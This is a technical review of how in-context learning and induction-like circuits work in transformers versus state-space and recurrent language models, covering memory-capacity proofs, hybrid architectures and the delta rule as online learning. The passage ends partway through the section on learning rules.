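# In-context learning and induction-like mechanisms in state-space and recurrent language models

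## In-context learning, induction heads and recurrent language models

In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve at a task using only information in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, a model shown a few English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word will usually supply the French. The ability drew wide notice with GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, and researchers have since tried to find out how it works inside the network. Most of that work concerns transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer keeps a record of every token (a word or piece of a word) it has processed and can use the whole record at each step.

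A recurrent model compresses the past into a recurrent state, a vector or matrix of fixed size that it updates once per token, rather than keeping a record of every token. Recurrent models include older networks such as the LSTM of 1997 and newer designs such as state-space models like Mamba, linear attention, and models that use the delta rule. They are appealing because processing a new token takes the same amount of computation at position 100,000 as at position 10, while a transformer has more to look through as the text gets longer. Some developers build hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with some softmax-attention layers. It is less clear how the compression affects in-context learning, and whether explanations that researchers worked out on transformers still apply.

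### Two measures and a test task

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) distinguish two meanings of in-context learning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The first is few-shot learning, which experimenters test by putting worked examples of a task into the prompt and checking whether accuracy rises with the number of examples. The second is a fall in loss with position in the text. The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a model that uses context well has a lower loss late in a document than early in it. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. This score can be computed without choosing a task, but it does not separate the different things that context can help with.

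Much of the research uses a simpler test called associative recall, in which a model must return the value that was paired with a given key earlier in the sequence. In the string "A 2 C 3 F 9 C ?", the right answer is 3 because 3 followed C earlier. The pairs are random and change from one sequence to the next, so the model cannot store the answers in its weights. In the usual versions, keys and values also come from one shared vocabulary. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) note in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* that a token that is a key in one sequence may be a value in another, so a model cannot rely on tokens having fixed roles.

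Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, made the associative recall task harder. Some attention-free models solved the single-query version perfectly but still trailed transformers at recall in real text, which suggested that the test was too easy. The new version, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), has several queries per sequence. For example, "A 2 C 3 F 9 C ? A ? F ?" requires the answers 3, 2 and 9. It also has a larger vocabulary, with 8,192 tokens in their experiments compared with fewer than 50 in earlier versions. Formally, the model must check at every position whether the current token occurred before and, if so, output the token that came after it. Applied to running text, this rule is induction, which predicts B after A B ... A.

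### Attention and the induction head

A softmax-attention head turns the vector at each position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, by multiplying it with three learned matrices. The output at position $t$ is a weighted average of the values so far:

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{ti}\,v_i,\qquad a_{ti}=\frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The better a key matches the query, the more of its value ends up in the output. Because of the exponential, a key that matches clearly better than the others gets nearly all the weight. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs to the vector at position $t$, which then goes on to the next layer.

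A single attention head cannot perform induction. To predict 3 after the second C in "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", a head must attend to the earlier 3, but the vector there encodes only "3" and its position, not the C before it. Transformers solve this with two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before and copies that token's information forward, so the vector at 3 also carries "preceded by C". The second is the induction head. Its query at the last C matches keys that carry "preceded by C", so it attends to the 3 and raises the probability of 3 as the next token. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

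Such a circuit is hard to identify from the weights of a large model, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output makes the model more likely to predict that token (copying).

They also made the broader claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They followed 34 transformers through training and removed attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times. In every model with more than one layer, the gap between the loss on tokens early and late in the context jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. Induction heads and a small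 bump in the training loss appeared in the same window. The models' predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book also changed in this window as one would expect from induction. They became better at finishing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", since "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Coincidence in time is weak evidence. Olsson and colleagues note that the models may first learn to combine layers at that moment, with induction heads as just one result. Two further experiments go beyond timing. The first was a causal intervention, in which researchers replace or remove an internal activation and measure the effect on the output. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, the models lost almost all in-context learning. But the review *Understanding AI from the Inside*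 (2026) stresses that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model relies on it at that checkpoint. The experiment therefore does not show that the ability arose because the head formed.

The second experiment therefore changed the formation itself. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend the key of a token with the key of its predecessor,

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(a)\,k_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(a)\bigr)\,k_{j-1},$$

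where $\sigma(a)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" does the previous-token head's work in advance. One-layer transformers, which otherwise never develop much in-context learning, now developed it, and deeper ones did so earlier. This is the result that matters most for recurrent models, because many of them have something very like a smeared key built in.

For large models, the evidence was only correlational, with as few as 15 checkpoints per run and no removals at full scale. It has since weakened for one of the two measures. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with heads that carry function vectors. A function vector is an activation that encodes the task shown in a prompt's examples and can induce that task in another prompt. To find the heads that carry one, they shuffled the answers in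 ten-example prompts, replaced a head's activation with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much this restored the correct answer. They then disabled each kind of head in 12 transformers of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, leaving intact the heads that scored high as both kinds.

Removing function-vector heads sharply reduced few-shot accuracy, while removing induction heads did about as much harm as removing random heads, at least in models above a billion parameters. On the loss-by-position measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, though the difference shrank with scale. The two kinds of head are still related. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that some, but not all, of the heads behind function vectors are induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw many induction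 heads become function-vector heads during training, but never the reverse. So the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning is well supported for loss by position in small transformers and doubtful for few-shot accuracy in large ones. A recurrent model could likewise do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### How induction heads form

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explain the abruptness in at least one small case. They trained a simplified transformer with two single-head layers on prompts of $N$ item–label pairs followed by a query item. They proved that if the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training moves the weights within only 19 dimensions, however large the model. In their experiments, only three of the 19 mattered: one links each label to the item before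 it, one matches the query against those linked items, and one passes the retrieved label to the output.

The three steps of the induction circuit form in the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. The output step forms first, after a time proportional to $N$, because even untrained attention returns an average of the context, and that average contains the right label. Matching forms next and the previous-token link last, both after a time proportional to $N^2$. The link forms quickly because the gradient on it is strong once the other two steps are in place. If this result carries over to realistic models, longer contexts should delay induction considerably.

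The jump does not seem to need a burst of special data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training samples that most promote induction heads are spread evenly across the whole run, and that the heads kept developing even with 95% of the samples in the critical window masked. Induction is also not permanently tied to particular heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that induction was present in the model Pythia 1B by about 6 billion tokens and in OLMo 1B by about 10 billion, but that the heads responsible for it kept changing afterwards. In a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, three different pairs of heads could perform induction, and *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) finds no simple way to predict which pair will do so from the size of the initial weights. If the heads responsible can change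 within a single transformer, it makes sense to search a recurrent model for the function rather than for a copy of the head.

### The recurrences in one notation

Linear attention is attention without the softmax. The output becomes $o_t=\sum_{i\le t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t)$, and since the query now stands outside everything that depends on $i$, the model can keep a running sum:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_t q_t$$

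The matrix $S_t$ is the recurrent state. Adding $v_t k_t^\top$ stores the value under the key, and multiplying by a query returns a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. If the keys are perpendicular unit vectors, a query equal to one of them returns its value exactly. But a $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ perpendicular directions, so with more than $d$ keys the values start to mix. Several proofs make this limit precise.

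Nothing ever leaves this state. Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced, adds a decay:

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^\top$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current token. The original Mamba, from Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, has a finer version of the same thing. It is a state-space model, a recurrent model with a state update that is linear in the state. For one channel of the input, that is, one coordinate $x_t$ of the token's vector, the update reads

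$$h_t=e^{\Delta_t A}h_{t-1}+\Delta_t B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t^\top h_t$$

In the terms used so far, $B_t$ is the key, $C_t$ is the query and $\Delta_t x_t$ is the value. Stacking the vectors $h_t$ of all channels as rows gives the matrix $S_t$. Every entry of this matrix has its own decay rate, whereas Mamba-2 uses one rate for a head's whole matrix.

The quantity $\Delta_t$ is the selection gate. Earlier state-space models used the same $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ at every step and so could not treat tokens differently according to their content. Mamba computes all three from the current token. In the simplest case Gu and Dao show that the update reduces to

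$$h_t=(1-g_t)\,h_{t-1}+g_t x_t,$$

with $g_t$ between 0 and 1. At $g_t=0$ the token leaves no trace. At $g_t=1$ it wipes out everything before it. One number thus sets both how strongly the token enters the state and how much of the old state survives, so a layer cannot write a token at full strength without forgetting. Older networks such as the LSTM have gates as well, but compute them from the previous state as well as the input, which rules out training on all positions in parallel. The modern gate gives up that access. As Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, emphasise, it depends only on the token's own vector in that layer, so it can favour a relevant token only if earlier layers have already marked the token as relevant.

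Decay fades all stored pairs alike. The delta rule is more selective: it first subtracts what is stored under a key and then writes the new value. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, write it as

$$S_t=S_{t-1}\bigl(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\bigr)+\beta_t v_t k_t^\top,$$

where $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the replacement. Suppose a text pairs C with 3 and later with 5. Linear attention, asked for C, returns the sum of the two values. With unit-length keys and $\beta_t=1$, the delta rule returns 5. The gated form multiplies the old state by $\alpha_t$ as well:

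$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}\bigl(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\bigr)+\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

Yang and colleagues tested what each part contributes by hiding one fact in a long text and checking whether models of 1.3 billion parameters could retrieve it. In 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, the pure delta rule retrieved the fact 98.8% of the time, while Mamba-2 retrieved it 30.4% of the time because decay had erased it. In 4,000 tokens of real essays, which leave far more information to clear from the state, the delta rule fell to 18.6% and Mamba-2 reached 56.2%. The gated delta rule reached about 92% in both tests. *Mamba-3* (2026) continues this line of work by deriving the decay and write terms with a different formula and allowing complex numbers in the state transition.

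### The short convolution

Most modern recurrent layers contain one more part that is easy to overlook. A short convolution is a learned weighted sum over the current token and a few tokens before it:

$$\tilde x_t=c_0\odot x_t+c_1\odot x_{t-1}+\dots+c_{w-1}\odot x_{t-w+1}$$

Each $c_j$ is a vector of learned weights, one per channel, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In Mamba, the convolution comes just before the recurrence. In Yang and colleagues' Gated DeltaNet, the queries, keys and values each pass through a separate convolution.

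With a convolution on its keys, a single recurrent layer can in principle perform induction. The convolution can make each key represent the previous token, while queries and values represent the current one. As the layer reads "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", it stores each token under the one before it, so 3 is stored under C. At the last step the query is C, and the state returns 3. The smeared key of Olsson and colleagues works the same way, but with softmax attention instead of a recurrent state. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that adding a simple convolution also lets a one-layer transformer solve MQAR, on which it otherwise does no better than chance. Mamba may therefore need only one layer for much of what a transformer does with two, and a search for a separate previous-token layer could find nothing simply because the convolution already supplies the previous token.

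### A recurrence as an attention-like matrix

Since these updates are linear in the state, one can unroll them. Starting from an empty state and substituting each step of Mamba-2 into the next gives, for three tokens,

$$\begin{pmatrix}o_1\\o_2\\o_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}k_1^\top q_1&0&0\\ \alpha_2\,k_1^\top q_2&k_2^\top q_2&0\\ \alpha_3\alpha_2\,k_1^\top q_3&\alpha_3\,k_2^\top q_3&k_3^\top q_3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}v_1\\v_2\\v_3\end{pmatrix}$$

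The matrix is lower-triangular because no output can depend on a later token, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight of token $j$ in the output at token $i$. Attention has a matrix of the same shape. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) derived this form for the original Mamba in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, and Dao and Gu showed that the recurrence and the matrix product compute the same function. The delta rule can be unrolled too, but its weights also depend on how much the keys in between overlap with the stored key.

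This gives researchers a way to apply tools from transformers to Mamba, such as maps of which token draws on which. The resemblance has limits. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, and a good match greatly reduces the weight on other tokens. In Mamba, a weight can be negative and grows only in proportion to the match, so every partly matching key affects the output. Each weight also shrinks with the decay at all the tokens in between. There are far more matrices to inspect, since the original Mamba has one for every channel. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision Mamba with 384 channels to a transformer of similar size with 3 heads. Researchers reconstruct these matrices afterwards, while the model itself holds only $S_t$, which has a fixed number of entries, so for long texts it cannot produce most patterns that softmax attention could.

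### Four theories and what they predict

Researchers have proposed four main theories of in-context learning. They answer partly different questions, so more than one may be right.

Read literally, the induction-circuit theory of Olsson and colleagues is a claim about two attention heads, and it implies that a model without attention either lacks in-context learning or gets it some other way. A result from Gu and Dao already counts against this reading. They trained a two-layer Mamba, which has no attention, on an induction task with 256-token sequences, and it was still perfectly accurate at a million tokens, though with a vocabulary of only 16. A broader reading concerns the two roles the heads play, which are marking each token with its predecessor and then matching and copying. It predicts that some part of a recurrent model fills each role, that disabling either part removes most of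 the in-context learning ability, and that this ability appears during training when those parts form. The short convolution is the natural candidate for the first role and the state for the second.

The second theory holds that the forward pass amounts to gradient descent. As the model reads examples, its activations change the way a small model's weights would if it were trained on those examples. Muşat and colleagues trace this idea to work on transformers by von Oswald and others in 2023. It carries over easily to recurrent models because the delta rule is exactly one gradient step on the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert S k_t-v_t\rVert^2$, with $\beta_t$ as the step size, and linear attention is a step on a cruder objective. If the theory is right, a recurrent model's error should fall with each example as the small model's would, and the order of the examples should matter because the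 model sees each only once. However, the gradient step is on the layer's internal keys and values. These correspond to the task's inputs and answers only if the model has already combined each input with its answer, which usually sits on a later token, so this theory also requires a previous-token step.

Implicit Bayesian inference describes what the model computes and leaves open how. Training texts come from many hidden sources (topics, styles, tasks), and the best predictor works out from the prompt which source $\theta$ is likely and averages accordingly:

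$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_\theta p(\text{next}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$$

The formula does not depend on the architecture, so any model that predicts well enough should approximate it. Recurrent models should therefore match transformers when a short summary of the prompt is enough. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) studies Mamba on one such task, predicting random sequences of zeros and ones from a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on those just before it. If each symbol depends only on the one before it, four running counts capture all the useful information in the prompt. A list of random names and phone numbers has no such summary, so in theory models with a fixed-size state should do worse than transformers on it.

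The fourth theory attributes in-context learning to the training data. Muşat and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Chan and others, which found that in-context learning in transformers depends on features typical of language, including burstiness (an item that has occurred once soon occurs again) and a long tail of rare items. If the data alone determine whether a model learns in context, a transformer and a recurrent model trained on the same text should either both acquire the ability or both fail to, and a change in burstiness should affect both in the same way. In a weaker version of the theory, such data only make in-context learning useful to acquire, so an architecture could train on the right data and still not acquire it.

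## Proofs about what a fixed-size memory can hold

The prediction that recurrent models will do worse than transformers on a list of random names and numbers is based on a counting argument. The argument uses only the fact that a prompt affects a recurrent model's later output solely through the recurrent state, so it doesn't depend on the details of gates, decay or the delta rule.

### Copying a random string

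Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved the simplest version in *Repeat After Me*. The prompt consists of $L$ random tokens from an alphabet of size $D$, then a marker that means "copy", and the model must reproduce the string. Their recurrent model has a finite set $\mathcal S$ of states, a rule $u$ that turns the old state and a token into a new state, and a rule $r$ that turns a state into an output token. Both rules may be arbitrarily complicated and use any number of parameters.

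Suppose the model is in state $s$ after the marker. Its first output token is $r(s)$. It reads this token back in and moves to the state $u(s,r(s))$, which fixes the second output token, and so on. The state $s$ therefore determines the entire output, and a model with $|\mathcal S|$ states can produce at most $|\mathcal S|$ different outputs. Each output is the correct copy of only one string, and there are $D^L$ equally likely strings, so

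$$\Pr[\text{correct copy}]\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal S|}{D^L}=2^{\,b-L\log_2 D},$$

where $b=\log_2|\mathcal S|$ is the size of the state in bits. To succeed at least half the time, the model needs $b\ge L\log_2 D-1$, so the state must grow in proportion to the string. A state that is ten bits too small copies at most one string in 1,024. Random strings are the worst case, however. Ordinary text is partly predictable and takes fewer bits per token, so the same state can hold a longer stretch of it.

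Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that copies strings of up to $D^n$ tokens with a width of only about $n\log D$. Its first layer labels each position with the $n$ tokens before it. Its second layer takes the last $n$ tokens of the output so far, finds the position with the same label, and outputs the token there. (A separate position signal handles the first $n$ tokens.) This is the induction circuit, except that it matches $n$ tokens instead of one. It can fail only if some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice in the string, which for random strings has a probability below $L^2D^{-n}$. For 1,000 random letters and $n=7$, that is about one in 8,000. Increasing $n$ by one multiplies the possible length by $D$, so the length grows exponentially with the size of the model.

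The counting argument also applies to the transformer, which has enough memory to copy long strings because its record of past tokens grows with the string. Jelassi and colleagues point out that this record is close to the smallest that would allow copying. The number of parameters, however, stays small.

### Looking up a single item

Associative recall needs no less memory than copying if the question comes last, even though the model outputs only one value instead of the whole string. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, proved this for four tasks, including associative recall and a simpler task called Index. In Index, the model reads $n$ tokens and then a number $i$, and must output the $i$-th token.

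In the proof, Alice has the tokens, runs the recurrent model over them and sends Bob the final state. Bob feeds in a number $i$ and reads off the answer. The state does not depend on $i$, so Bob can restart from it with every other $i$ and recover the whole sequence. The state must therefore contain as much information as the sequence. Any recurrent model whose state grows more slowly than $n$ fails once $n$ is large enough. A transformer with a fixed number of parameters can solve all four tasks at any length.

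Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, cannot recover parts of the prompt that the state has lost. Bob can generate the whole chain from the state and the question, so the chain adds no information about Alice's tokens. It does help with computation, because it gives the model more steps to work with. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Wen and colleagues proved that a small recurrent model with a chain of thought can solve some problems that no small recurrent model can solve without one.

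Some tasks require retrieval even though they don't appear to, such as deciding whether a graph is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects each pair of nodes. A graph can encode a string of bits by connecting each node $a$ to one of two hubs, depending on whether bit $a$ is 0 or 1. Adding an edge between nodes $k$ and $k+1$ then makes the graph a tree exactly when bits $k$ and $k+1$ differ, because only then does the edge join the two clusters. A model that reads this edge last must have stored the whole string. With a chain of thought, a transformer of constant size can solve the task by walking through the graph and looking up each next edge in the prompt.

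Adding a single attention layer on top of the recurrent layers removes the limit. Wen and colleagues proved that such a hybrid, with a constant-size recurrent part, solves the four lookup tasks directly. With a chain of thought, it can carry out any computation that takes polynomial time. The recurrent part tracks the current step, and the attention layer retrieves text the model generated earlier.

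They also tested the idea on questions that require two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer. They mixed these two with up to six other paragraphs and used only questions that every model could answer from the two alone. As the number of paragraphs grew, a Mamba model's accuracy fell more than that of a transformer or a hybrid with four attention layers. When the two useful paragraphs always came last, all three models' accuracy stayed steady, so prompt length alone did not cause the drop.

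### Why induction takes two attention layers

A one-layer transformer keeps every token, but it still has to grow with the input to perform induction. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision can perform induction on $n$ tokens only if $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. Two layers need only a constant number of heads, constant width and about $\log n$ bits of precision. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers also suffice for induction that matches several preceding tokens.

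Alice and Bob appear in this proof too. Alice has bits $f_1,\dots,f_k$, and Bob wants the one at position $i^*$. Together they form the sequence

$$e_1\,f_1\,e_2\,f_2\,\dots\,e_k\,f_k\;?$$

where $e_i$ is "?" at $i=i^*$ and 0 elsewhere. Induction on the final "?" gives $f_{i^*}$. The output of a softmax head is a sum of weighted values divided by the sum of the weights. Alice can work out her tokens' share of both sums without knowing $i^*$, since the query always comes from the final "?" and each of her keys and values depends only on her own token and its position. She sends Bob that share, which takes about $mp$ bits per head, and Bob adds his own and reads off the answer. Because he could have asked for any of her $k$ bits, her message must be at least $k$ bits long.

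The transformer still has every token, so memory is not the bottleneck. In a single layer, nothing has marked $f_{i^*}$ as the token after "?", and the final position receives only a few averages. The proof fails if each key depends on the preceding token, because Alice would then need Bob's tokens to compute her share. The smeared key and the short convolution both create this dependence, so the bound does not cover one-layer transformers that have either.

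A recurrent update rule can solve this three-symbol task with eight bits of state, however long the text is. Six bits record which symbol last followed each of the three symbols, at two bits each (one of the four values means "none yet"), and the other two bits record the previous symbol. A recurrent model is therefore limited by the number of separate associations it must hold, not by the length of the text. In the recall tasks of Wen and colleagues, this number grows with the text because the vocabulary does.

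### Interference between stored pairs

The counting argument allows any update rule. Real recurrent layers have particular rules, and these can lose information well before the state is full. Take two keys of length one, $k_1$ and $k_2$, with an overlap of $k_1^\top k_2=0.5$, and store $v_1$ under the first and then $v_2$ under the second. Linear attention simply adds the two pairs:

$$S=v_1k_1^\top+v_2k_2^\top,\qquad Sk_1=v_1+0.5\,v_2,\qquad Sk_2=0.5\,v_1+v_2$$

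Both answers contain half of the wrong value. The delta rule at full strength ($\beta=1$) first removes what the state returns for $k_2$, which is $0.5\,v_1$, and then writes $v_2$:

$$S=v_1k_1^\top-0.5\,v_1k_2^\top+v_2k_2^\top,\qquad Sk_2=v_2,\qquad Sk_1=0.75\,v_1+0.5\,v_2$$

The second key now returns exactly the right value. The first key returns three quarters of its own value and still half of the second value. The delta rule thus keeps the newest pair accurate, partly by weakening older ones.

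A matrix that returns both values exactly exists because the two keys point in different directions, so the error after a single pass comes from the writing rule, not the size of the matrix. The additive rule never reaches that matrix. The delta rule approaches it if the text repeats the pairs, and one more pass over both cuts the remaining error to a quarter, giving $0.9375\,v_1+0.125\,v_2$ for the first key.

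### A phone book in an 8-billion-parameter model

A real model's memory capacity is easy to calculate. A random ten-digit number takes $\log_2 10^{10}\approx 33.2$ bits, so the numbers in a 1,000-entry phone book take about 33,000 bits. The names might take about as many.

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, trained a Mamba-2 with 8 billion parameters. It has 56 layers of width 4,096, which each layer doubles internally to 8,192 channels, and every channel has 128 numbers of state:

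$$56\times 8{,}192\times 128\approx 58.7\text{ million numbers}$$

At 16 bits per number, the state holds about 940 million bits, or 28,000 times the 33,000 bits of the phone book. Even at one bit per number, it could hold more than 1,700 such books. Each layer divides its state among 128 heads, and a single head's 8,192 numbers hold 131,000 bits at 16 bits each, about four times what the phone numbers need.

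The copying theorem gives a similarly loose bound. With this model's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a random token takes about 18 bits to store, so the theorem guarantees failure only for strings longer than about 52 million tokens. The model was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, yet it starts to get phone numbers wrong at around 500 tokens, as a later section describes.

A capacity bound proves that every recurrent model fails on long enough inputs, but it does not explain why a particular model fails on short ones. Jelassi and colleagues note that their bound applies only to very long inputs in practice, and that pretrained Mamba models fail to copy text that their state has enough bits to hold.

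The same caution applies to an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained small Mamba models on the tree problem. Even with a chain of thought, accuracy dropped as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 nodes. But a 64-node graph of the kind described above contains only 62 random bits apart from the choice of $k$, and four 16-bit numbers could store those. The theorem therefore cannot explain the drop, even though the drop is in the direction it predicts.

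Interference is one possible reason for failure on short inputs. Random keys with 128 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.09. But if one additive head stores 1,000 key-value pairs, with values of equal length in random directions, the unwanted values add up to a vector about 2.8 times as long as the wanted one. A model could reduce the damage by spreading the pairs over many heads and layers, but training may not teach it to. Another possible reason is that the selection gate writes the wrong tokens. Yarden and colleagues found that this same Mamba-2 model still does much worse than transformers when the name comes before the phone book. Lack of room is not a plausible explanation there, because the model needs to keep only that name and one 33-bit number.

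### What a hybrid can save

If recurrent layers are good at carrying a small summary forward and attention is good at fetching an exact item, a task that needs both should favour a hybrid. Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, turned this idea into theorems about two tasks. In selective copying, some tokens are numbers from 1 to $N$ and the rest come from a set of $M$ ordinary tokens. The most recent number determines which token to copy. If it is 3, the model must copy the third token from the end.

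A purely recurrent model has to store the last $N$ tokens because it may need to recall any of them, depending on the number. This takes at least $N\log_2 M$ bits. In a transformer with sliding windows, each layer looks back only a limited distance. The most recent number may be far back in a text of length $L$, so the windows must add up to a length proportional to $L$. The hybrid uses a Mamba layer to carry the latest number forward and an attention layer with a window of about $N$ tokens to look back by that number of places.

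The second task is associative recall with an encoded key. Zeros and ones scattered through the text spell out a word in binary, and the model must output the token that followed that word's last occurrence. With $W$ possible words, a recurrent model needs a state of at least about $W\log W$ bits, and a windowed transformer again needs window sizes that add up to about $L$. For uniformly random words, a three-layer hybrid succeeds 99% of the time with a window of about $W$ tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors.

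Cooper and colleagues conclude that hybrids need less working memory than either a pure transformer or a pure recurrent model. Their bounds support the comparison with the transformer but not the one with the recurrent model, because a window of $N$ tokens takes at least about as many bits as the state it replaces. The hybrid does save parameters over the recurrent model, since a larger state in Mamba requires larger weight matrices to write and read it, while a wider attention window needs no new weights.

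They also trained small models on these tasks. On selective copying, a two-layer hybrid with about 2,000 parameters was perfectly accurate, while pure models with six times as many parameters reached about 90%. The hybrid did no better than the pure models when its attention layer came first, as one would expect if the recurrent layer has to prepare what attention looks up. On the encoded-key task, hybrids with close to a million parameters got just over 50%, and no pure model exceeded 40%. The theorem guarantees that a 99% solution exists for random words, but training did not find one.

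Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, proved a stronger separation with layers that use the gated delta rule. Suppose a program has a long list and several variables that point to positions in it, and it repeatedly swaps the variables' values before printing the item that one of them points to. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes this kind of task as tracking pointer updates and then retrieving a value. A hybrid model can do both steps. A recurrent model can follow the swaps but cannot hold a list of unlimited length, while a transformer can access the list but, under a standard assumption about circuits, cannot follow arbitrarily many swaps with a fixed number of layers.

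Attention layers can use far more memory than recurrent ones at long context lengths, so it matters how few are enough. In the configuration that Merrill and colleagues compare, an attention layer with shared keys and values takes 128 MiB at 32,000 tokens, while a gated-delta layer takes about 1 MiB. One way to reduce the resources attention needs is to let each token attend to only a few earlier ones. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention*, proved that this works if those tokens are selected by content. They studied recall in which a key's value depends on its context, so that "pay with" goes with "dollar" in one country and "pound" in another. For a table of $n$ entries, a recurrent layer followed by content-dependent sparse attention needs only about $\log n$ state dimensions, but it needs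 at least about $n/k$ if the attention pattern is fixed and reads at most $k$ tokens.

Adding recurrent layers cannot always make up for having fewer attention layers. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of lookups in which each result determines where to look next and the tables appear in the reverse order of their use. For the shortest chain, three full-attention layers can solve the task, but one full-attention layer followed by 4,096 linear-attention layers cannot. This does not contradict the result that one attention layer is enough with a chain of thought, because here the model must answer without one. The theorem also applies only to extremely long inputs. For a model of width 4,096 with 16-bit numbers, the shortest chain requires a prompt of more than $2^{16{,}000}$ tokens.

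## Proofs about which learning rules a recurrent model can carry out

Capacity limits how much of a prompt a recurrent model can remember, but doesn't determine what the model does with the examples it has read. Several proofs establish this for tasks simple enough to analyse, most often linear regression. In that task, each prompt contains input vectors $x_i$ with labels $y_i=w^\top x_i$, followed by a query input $x_q$ whose label the model must predict. The hidden weights $w$ change from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the examples.

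### A gradient step as a read from the state

Suppose one fitted a small linear model with weights $\hat w$ to the $N$ examples by gradient descent. The squared error and its gradient are

$$L(\hat w)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^N(\hat w^\top x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \nabla L(\hat w)=\sum_{i=1}^N(\hat w^\top x_i-y_i)\,x_i.$$

At $\hat w=0$ every prediction is zero, so the gradient is just $-\sum_i y_ix_i$. One step of size $\eta$ leads to $\hat w=\eta\sum_i y_ix_i$, and the prediction for the query is

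$$\hat y_q=\eta\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,x_i^\top x_q.$$

Linear attention computes the same sum. With $x_i$ as the key, $y_i$ as the value and $x_q$ as the query, its state after the examples is $S=\sum_i y_ix_i^\top$. Its output $Sx_q$ equals the prediction up to the constant factor $\eta$, which the layer's weights can absorb. The layer never calculates an error, and its stored sum matches the gradient step only because the step starts from zero.

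Take $x_1=(1,0)$ with $y_1=2$, and $x_2=(0,1)$ with $y_2=-1$. The state is $2\,(1,0)-1\,(0,1)=(2,-1)$, and with $\eta=1$ the prediction for $x_q=(3,1)$ is $6-1=5$. This is exact because the two inputs are perpendicular and have length one. A third example, $x_3=(1,1)$ with $y_3=1$, fits the weights $(2,-1)$ exactly, so a good learner would not change them. Linear attention still adds $(1,1)$, which changes the state to $(3,0)$ and the prediction for the same query to 9. A smaller $\eta$ would shrink this estimate of the weights but not correct its direction.

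### The delta rule as online learning

Online gradient descent takes a step after each example and measures the error at the current weights instead of at zero. For a state $S$ and the loss $\tfrac12\lVert Sk_t-v_t\rVert^2$, the gradient is $(Sk_t-v_t)k_t^\top$, so a step of size $\beta_t$ gives

$$S_t=S_{t-1}-\beta_t(S_{t-1}k_t-v_t)k_t^\top=S_{t-1}(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top,$$

which is the delta rule. In the example, with $\beta_t=1$, the first two steps again lead to $(2,-1)$. For the third input the state already predicts $2-1=1$, so the error is zero and nothing changes.

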